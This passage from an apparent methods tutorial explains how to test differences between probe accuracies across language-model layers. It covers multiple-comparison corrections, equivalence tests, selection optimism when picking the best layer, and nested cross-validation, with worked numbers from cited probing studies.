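In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared a linear probe with a Gaussian one, which models the activations of each class as a normal distribution. They trained the probes to predict grammatical properties, such as tense and gender, from a few neurons (single dimensions of the activation vector). They also used each kind of probe to rank the neurons by importance. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, property and layer in a multilingual BERT.

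Antverg and Belinkov used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the accuracy differences for the 156 combinations by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones have the higher ranks. This test treats the combinations as the random sample, whereas McNemar's test treats the test items as the sample. The Wilcoxon test can therefore support a claim about which probe tends to do better across tasks, even if the difference on any single task is too small to detect.

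When each probe used its own ranking, the Gaussian probe was significantly better than the linear probe with 10 or 50 neurons. It was not significantly better with 150, but that result alone would not have shown that its advantage had gone. Antverg and Belinkov also ran the test in the opposite direction for 150 neurons and found that the linear probe was significantly better.

The 156 combinations are not independent, because they consist of 52 pairs of language and property, each at three layers. A property that suits the Gaussian probe at layer 2 may well suit it at layer 7 too, so the p-values are probably too small. Averaging the differences over the three layers before testing would leave 52 values and remove this source of dependence, although pairs from the same language would still be related. The paper also reports many such tests, so the p-values need correcting for multiple comparisons.

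### Testing whether two probes are equally accurate

A non-significant difference can mean that two probes are equally accurate or that the test set is too small to detect a difference. The layer-8 probe alone was right on 30 sentences and the layer-7 probe alone on 20, which gave a p-value of 0.16. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with one larger than many of the differences that papers interpret.

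An equivalence test can provide evidence that the difference in accuracy is small. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the claim, and runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the true difference is above the negative margin, and the other tests whether it is below the positive margin. If both are significant, the researcher concludes that the accuracies are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between the negative and positive margins.

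With a margin of 1 point, 1,000 sentences and 5% disagreement, the 90% interval is ±1.2 points wide around the observed difference, so the test could not show equivalence even if the two accuracies were identical. For 80% power when the true difference is zero, the researcher needs

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,q}{\text{margin}^2}$$

or about 4,300 items. A margin of 0.5 points would take about 17,100.

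*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with probes that have hidden layers on 12 combinations of model and dataset. The AUCs differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 and by at most 0.005 in ten, which the paper cites as evidence that the information about truthfulness is approximately linear. Each AUC was an average over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 0.025. With a standard deviation of 0.025, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.02, twice the largest observed gap. A large difference is unlikely because the gaps were small in all 12 combinations, but a paired confidence interval for each combination would show how small a difference the data can rule out.

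Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, since they could otherwise widen it until the test succeeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its margins in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A probing study can run a similar check by training the same kind of probe on one layer with two different seeds, then running the full comparison on the pair. If the comparison often finds a significant difference, the test is leaving out variation from the probe seed.

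## Comparing many layers and choosing the best one

McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap work for comparing two layers that the researcher picked before seeing any scores. For most claims about layer-wise curves, however, the researcher first plots the curve, notices a peak and then asks whether it is real. Searching for the largest of many noisy differences makes false positives likely and inflates the score at the peak.

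### Counting the comparisons

A network with $L$ layers has $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of layers, which is 66 pairs for 12 layers and 496 for 32. Suppose all 12 layers are equally accurate and the researcher tests every pair at the 5% level. On average, 3.3 tests will be significant by chance. These false positives come in clusters, because a layer that scores high by chance beats several others at once. If the errors are normal and equally correlated, about 72% of such experiments produce at least one false positive.

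That 72% is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate, a looser standard, is the average share of false positives among the significant results. A claim that accuracy peaks at layer 8 fails if a single key comparison is wrong, so the family-wise rate suits it. Researchers who plan to retest the findings of a broad search on new data can use the false discovery rate instead.

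### Three corrections applied to the same p-values

Suppose a researcher plans in advance to compare layer 6 with six other layers and gets the p-values below. Each correction sets a limit that a p-value must not exceed.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | All three |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
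| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | None |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | None |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. With six tests, Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Both methods keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests depend on one another. Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so it is the better default.

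The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively dependent. Comparisons between layers do not always meet this condition, because a lucky score at layer 8, for instance, raises its lead over layer 7 and lowers layer 9's lead over it. A stricter version that works under any dependence divides the limits by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$ for $m$ tests, which is about 4.8 for 66 pairs of layers.

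The correction has to include every comparison that could have led to the claim. If the researcher had chosen layer 6 because it scored highest of 12, the number of comparisons would be 66 instead of six. The Bonferroni limit would then be 0.00076, and even the p-value of 0.001 would be above it.

Corrections for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusions. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) fully trained six neural networks for EEG, the recording of brain activity from the scalp, on each of five datasets, starting once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. The 95% interval for the benefit of pretraining excluded zero in 9 of 30 cases, and five of these remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 language models for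 facts about the spelling of words. For word length, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy shrank with model size (p = 0.005), but after a Holm correction for 21 such tests, the p-value was at least 0.09.

### A test based on the largest difference

Bonferroni and Holm corrections don't account for how neighbouring layers often give nearly the same predictions. Suppose 12 layers form four blocks of three, and the layers in each block agree on every sentence. Only six comparisons are then distinct, but Bonferroni still corrects for all 66 pairs of layers.

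A permutation test on the largest difference accounts for choosing the best of many layers. It extends the test for two probes, which swaps their results on randomly chosen sentences.

1. For each pair of layers, compute McNemar's $z$ and note the largest absolute value among all the pairs.
2. Toss a coin for each test sentence. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of the score difference on that sentence for every pair of layers at once.
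3. Recompute all the $z$ values and record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. Any pair whose original $z$ is above the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima is significant, with a family-wise error rate of about 5%.

Reversing all the differences for a sentence together preserves the correlations between layers. Two layers that always agree therefore add no extra chances for a large difference. With 66 pairs, Bonferroni requires $z$ above 3.37. The permutation test would require about 3.27 for 12 equally correlated layers, but only about 2.57 for the four blocks if they are equally correlated. With 1,000 sentences and 5% disagreement, a $z$ of 3.37 corresponds to a gap of 2.4 points, and 2.57 to a gap of 1.8. Layer 8's 1-point lead over layer 7 in the tense example is smaller than both.

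This version of the test accounts only for variation from the choice of test sentences. To support a claim about the training procedure, it would need one coin toss per checkpoint instead of one per sentence. A significant result would then require at least six checkpoints, just as the exact McNemar test requires at least six disagreements.

### The dead salmon, and what correction leaves behind

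In a well-known 2009 demonstration, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tested whether each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with the sentiment of the sentence. Many combinations of layer and component had a p-value below 0.05, which requires a correlation of only 0.11 with 300 sentences. Testing 20 components at each of 12 layers, for example, would produce about 12 false positives in 240 tests. The paper did not correct for multiple comparisons,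 but states that these weak correlations should disappear under a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

Probes on this random network might still beat chance after a correction, because the network's vectors can contain information about sentiment. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" tends to come from negative reviews. This accuracy would not show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

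That conclusion requires a comparison with random networks of the same architecture. In the paper, testing probes against such networks removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Other baselines are narrower. For example, replacing a single block's weights with random ones tests whether that block's training matters.

A probe's score on an untrained network also depends on the network's random weights. In the EEG study, probes on an untrained copy matched or beat those on the pretrained network for three of six models on sleep staging and three of six on emotion recognition. But when Jeon and colleagues drew a second set of random weights for each of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the probe's score changed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. A researcher who compares the best layer of a trained network with that of a random one should therefore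 average over several random networks and choose the best layer the same way for every network.

### Multilevel models as an alternative

Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012) that a multilevel model can often replace these corrections. They doubt that many true differences are exactly zero, and worry more about estimates that are too large or have the wrong sign. Correcting a p-value leaves an exaggerated estimate unchanged, while a multilevel model moves all the estimates towards their common average, further when the data are noisier.

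Let $A_\ell$ be the measured accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $\bar A$ the average over layers. If the true accuracies have variance $\tau^2$ and each measurement adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate for a layer is

$$\hat\theta_\ell = \bar A + B\,(A_\ell-\bar A), \qquad B=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Error that all layers share, such as an easy test set, is not part of $\sigma^2$, because it raises every layer equally.

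Suppose the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.2 points across layers, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The variance of the true accuracies is then about $1.2^2-1.0^2=0.44$, and $B$ is about $0.44/1.44=0.31$. If a layer measures 2 points above average, its true accuracy is estimated to be about 0.6 points above average.

The model also requires a larger measured difference when the layers have similar accuracies. Shrinking multiplies the difference between two layers by $B$ but its standard error only by $\sqrt B$, so for a 95% interval to exclude zero, the measured difference must exceed $1.96/\sqrt B$ times its original standard error. That threshold is 3.5 in this example, slightly above the 3.37 required by a Bonferroni correction for 66 pairs. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points, $B$ would be 0.9 and the threshold would fall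 to 2.07, while the Bonferroni threshold would still be 3.37.

The simple model ignores the order of the layers. Neighbouring layers usually have similar accuracies, so a model that pulls each layer's estimate towards those of its neighbours would be more realistic. The method also needs an estimate of $\tau^2$, which is imprecise with only 12 layers. If that estimate is zero, the model gives every layer the same accuracy. A Bayesian fit avoids this by averaging over plausible values of $\tau^2$.

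### Why the best score is too high

Selection optimism arises even without a significance test. Suppose that $L$ layers all have true accuracy $\mu$, and that their measured accuracies have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest measured accuracy exceeds $\mu$ by an average of $1.63\sigma$ when $L = 12$ and $2.07\sigma$ when $L = 32$. If $\sigma$ is 1 percentage point, the best of 12 equally good layers looks about 1.6 points better than it is, on average.

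Errors are usually correlated, because the layers share test sentences. If any two layers have correlation $\rho$, each error is the sum of a part common to all layers, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a part specific to the layer, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The common part has no influence on which layer comes out on top, and it averages to zero. Only the specific part produces optimism:

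$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\ell A_\ell\Big]-\mu = m_L\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $m_L$ is the expected maximum of $L$ independent standard normal values. With 12 layers, 1 point of noise and a correlation of 0.9, the optimism is $1.63\times\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.5 points.

The optimism from test sampling can also be calculated from the disagreement rate $q$, without estimating the correlation separately. On $n$ test items, the difference in measured accuracy between two equally accurate layers has variance $q/n$, which equals $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The optimism is therefore about $m_L\sqrt{q/2n}$. For 12 layers, 1,000 sentences and 5% disagreement, this is 0.8 points, nearly as large as the gap between layers 7 and 8.

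Choosing the best layer produces the most optimism when all layers are equally good. The error of the chosen layer cannot exceed the largest error of any layer, and it is usually smaller if some layers are too inaccurate to be chosen. If one layer is far better than the rest, the researcher would choose it regardless of the noise, so there is almost no optimism.

Ignoring the correlation leads to large overestimates. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, studied a program that tries many classifiers on a dataset and keeps the best. They calculated a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ for $K$ candidates, where $\sigma$ is the ordinary test sampling error, and it averaged 1.30 points. They also measured how far the best test score exceeded the test score of the candidate that validation data would have selected. This difference grew from 0.11 points with two candidates to 0.27 with 80.

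Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the fivefold gap to noise that the candidates share. Part of the gap comes from the formula, which uses $\sqrt{2\ln 40}$, or 2.72, although the expected maximum of 40 independent normal values is only 2.16. The effect was also uneven across the datasets in the average. The two ways of choosing gave the same test score on two thirds of them, and the largest difference was 3.25 points.

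### How much optimism studies have measured

In the EEG study, Jeon and colleagues trained a linear probe at every stage of each network, with pretrained and with random weights. On three of their datasets, they compared the highest test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. The highest test score was greater by 0.034 on average over 36 combinations, and by 0.191 at most.

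Choosing the layer by test score also affected claims about where the information is. The layer with the highest test score can never score below the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates, so this method makes the middle of the network look at least as good as the end. In 9 of the 36 combinations, choosing the layer on validation data instead turned an earlier layer's apparent advantage into a disadvantage of more than 0.01. For LuMamba, the gap on an Alzheimer's dataset went from +0.006 to −0.139. A real advantage remained in 11 combinations. The largest was 0.202, but the same architecture with random weights had an advantage of 0.183, so pretraining was not the cause.

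Two studies of language models found a much smaller optimistic bias. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 layers in each of their models on 11 tasks. The best layer's score was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the score with the layer selected on held-out data, depending on the task. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to detect false answers and found a bias of at most 0.010.

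| Task | Examples used for scoring | Optimism or selection penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, Alzheimer's disease | 159, from four people | 0.075 on average, up to 0.191 |
| EEG, imagined movement, four classes | 1,152 | 0.016 on average, up to 0.042 |
| EEG, imagined movement, two classes | 2,600 | 0.011 on average, up to 0.041 |
| Spelling facts in language models | About 800 per task | 0.001 to 0.019, averaged over 16 models |
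| False answers in language models | 4,135 to 20,000 | At most 0.010 |

The EEG averages for each dataset come from the individual results that Jeon and colleagues published. Sample size explains much of the spread. Under the formula, optimism is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items, so going from 159 to 2,600 items should divide it by 4, but the measured averages differ by a factor of 7. The 159 recordings came from four people, and recordings from the same person are not independent, so the effective sample was smaller than 159.

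Optimism explains only part of the gap in the EEG figures between the highest test score and the chosen layer's score. The gap also grows if a small validation set leads the researcher to choose a layer that really is worse. The Alzheimer's dataset had only 157 validation recordings, and near-ties between layers made the choice erratic. For one model, the benefit of pretraining was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because the validation scores led to different choices of layer.

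The layers were also more alike in the language models. On one dataset, Lee and colleagues found that layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B all had an AUC above 0.93, and the best layer had 0.943, so choosing the wrong layer from this group would lower the AUC by less than about 0.013. The optimism may still be larger in some individual models than in the averages over 16 models.

### Choosing a layer without inflating its score

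The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on validation data, then evaluate only that layer, once, on the test data. Both sets need to be large enough, which can be difficult with a few hundred examples. Nested cross-validation uses every example for both choosing and evaluating while keeping the two steps separate.

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds, keeping related examples together, and set one fold aside.
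2. Run a separate three-fold cross-validation for every layer within the remaining four folds. Pick the layer with the highest average score.
3. Train a new probe at that layer on all four folds and score it on the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five scores.

Lee and colleagues used five outer and three inner folds for their check. With 12 layers, this requires 185 probes, which usually take only minutes to train on saved activations. Different outer folds may pick different layers, so the average accuracy across the outer folds describes the whole procedure of picking a layer and training a probe there. If the folds pick layers 6, 8, 8, 11 and 7, the researcher has a fair estimate of accuracy but little basis for naming one best layer.

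A common shortcut for choosing a layer leaks a little information from the test fold. Acharya and colleagues divided their examples into three folds and chose the layer for each test fold by its scores on the other two. But the probe they scored on the second fold was trained on the first and third, so when the first fold was the test fold, its labels had already influenced the choice of layer. Full nesting would have required training new probes without the test fold. The leak is probably small here, because the total optimism they measured was at most 0.019.

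Testing layers with new probe seeds is only a partial substitute for testing them on new data. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) used one seed to shortlist about four layers and seven other seeds to choose among them, so that a single lucky seed could not decide the result. But all the seeds shared the same network and training text, so a layer could still be chosen because of errors that don't change with the seed. The published score also comes from the same seven seeds used to make the final choice.

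Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing a layer. Lee and colleagues compared three approaches to detecting false answers, averaging results over three models and three datasets. Always using the middle layer gave an AUC of 0.941, picking the best single layer with hindsight gave 0.952, and averaging the predictions of the five layers with the best cross-validation scores gave 0.954. Someone who only needs a working detector loses little by fixing the layer in advance, and nothing by averaging several. Researchers do need to compare layers if they want to claim where the network encodes a property.

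### Peak layer, onset and centre of gravity

Many papers reduce a curve of probe accuracy across layers to a single number. Noise affects different summaries in different ways, and the standard errors of the individual accuracies don't show how uncertain a summary is.

A tiny change in accuracy can change which layer scores best. If two layers truly differ by 0.5 points and their probes disagree on 5% of 1,000 test sentences, the test will rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Comparing more layers makes errors more likely. Lee and colleagues found that the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 14, 12 and 13 on the three datasets. Since neighbouring layers score so similarly, these results are weak evidence that the datasets rely on different layers.

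The onset is the first layer, or the first moment in training, at which accuracy passes a threshold. It is very uncertain if the curve rises slowly, because a small error in accuracy then moves the crossing point a long way. Noise also tends to make the measured onset too early. Suppose the threshold is 70%, the true accuracy is 69% at five checkpoints in a row, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. There is then a 58% chance that at least one measurement reaches the threshold.

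*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* shows how large this uncertainty can be. The study probed OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps early in its training. One task used pairs of sentences whose morality depends on several words together, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them. The onset was the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70. Four data splits, each with 40 test pairs, gave onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. Averaged over the splits as well, accuracy first reached the threshold at step 5,000, where it was 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.025 over splits. With four splits, the standard error is about 0.013, so the average was less than one standard error above the threshold.

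The paper places the onset of the combined moral judgment after that of sentiment (step 2,000) and before that of grammatical word order and agreement (step 6,000). But two of the four splits would put it after the grammar task, whose onset came from a single split, so the claim that it comes before grammar is not secure. The paper bases its main argument on a different finding rather than the order of onsets. A probe trained on three kinds of sentence pair reached 85% accuracy on a fourth kind, compared with 60% for a classifier given only which words occurred.

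The same paper reports that the peak layer changed between probe seeds in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. The layers where moral information was easiest to read seemed to differ from those that most affected the model's output, but the paper treats this only as a lead for future work, partly because the peak was unstable.

If accuracy is nearly the same at every layer, the layer with the highest accuracy isn't meaningfully the best. For single morally loaded words, average accuracy was already about 95% by step 4,000 and hardly changed afterwards. The paper therefore measured fragility, the amount of random noise needed in the activations to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. Late layers needed 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large, and after rescaling the ratio was only about 2. A pattern across layers in a new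 measure can therefore mostly reflect the size of the activations.

The centre of gravity is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer contributes:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,w_\ell}{\sum_{\ell}w_\ell}$$

Each $w_\ell$ can be the layer's accuracy or the weight a probe gives the layer when it reads a mixture of layers. Averaging makes $C$ steadier than the peak, but partly because $C$ responds little to the shape of the curve. If accuracy rises evenly from 85% at layer 1 to 90% at layer 12, $C$ is 6.56, while a flat curve gives 6.50. If $C$ instead uses mixture weights, training can shift weight between neighbouring layers that hold the same information with almost no effect on the loss.

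### An interval for the peak's location

A bootstrap can show how firmly the data support a particular peak. The researcher needs each layer's prediction for every test sentence.

1. Draw a new test set of the same size with replacement, using the same drawn sentences for all layers. If the sentences come in groups, draw whole groups.
2. Compute every layer's accuracy on the drawn sentences and record which layer is highest, dividing the point equally between tied layers.
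3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the share of draws that each layer wins.

In the tense example, layer 8 was right and layer 7 wrong on 30 sentences, and the reverse was true on 20. If these two layers were the only candidates, layer 8 would win about 92% of the draws. That sounds more convincing than the p-value of 0.16 from McNemar's test, but both results come from the same evidence.

The draws come from the observed results, including the luck that put layer 8 ahead, so they favour the observed peak, and the shares are not probabilities that a layer is truly the best. Like the paired tests, the draws also leave out retraining. A claim about the checkpoint therefore again requires several data splits, and a claim about the training procedure requires several checkpoints.

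A set of candidate layers often reflects the uncertainty better than a single peak. To build the set, the researcher can run the test based on the largest difference and keep every layer that is not significantly worse than the highest-scoring one. With a family-wise error rate of 5%, the set contains the truly best layer at least 95% of the time. The data may only support a result such as "the peak is somewhere in layers 5 to 10". Researchers can similarly report an interval for an onset or a centre of gravity by recomputing it in each bootstrap draw.

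### Whether BERT's layers form a linguistic pipeline

Older language software worked in stages. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally linked expressions that refer to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick proposed that BERT's layers follow roughly this order. In another 2019 paper, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah similarly placed surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning near the top.

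Tenney and colleagues based the order on two summaries. One was the centre of gravity of a probe's layer weights. For the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to all layers up to a certain depth. If $S_\ell$ is the score with layers 0 to $\ell$, the "expected layer" is the average depth at which the score improves:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,(S_\ell-S_{\ell-1})}{S_L-S_0}$$

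Errors in the last score have a large effect on this average, because the formula multiplies the final improvement by the highest layer number. Suppose a 24-layer network has a total improvement of 10 points and an expected layer of 6. If noise raises only the last score by 0.5 points, the expected layer becomes about 6.9. A one-layer difference between two tasks could therefore come from an error too small to notice in the scores.

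Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both studies in 2022 in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and judged the evidence for separate stages inconclusive. Their probe, GridLoc, takes account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers. With it they found stronger regularities than those across layers. They accept that BERT's structure reflects linguistic distinctions, but doubt that depth is the best way to describe it.

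Later evidence supports part of each position. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the average depth at which probes read each property differed little between pretraining seeds, so these averages are not just accidents of one checkpoint. But stable averages do not establish a sequence of stages, because two tasks can have averages of 6.2 and 6.8 in every checkpoint while drawing on almost the same layers. The averages can also differ because one task is harder to learn from the available examples.

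Testing the proposed order would require comparing tasks within each checkpoint. The eight tasks that Tenney and colleagues used form 28 pairs. A researcher could compute the difference in average depth for each pair on all 25 MultiBERTs, retrain the probes on new data splits, and correct the intervals for the number of comparisons. That would show which tasks have reliably different average depths. Showing that the tasks occupy separate stages would also require reporting how much their layer-wise curves overlap.
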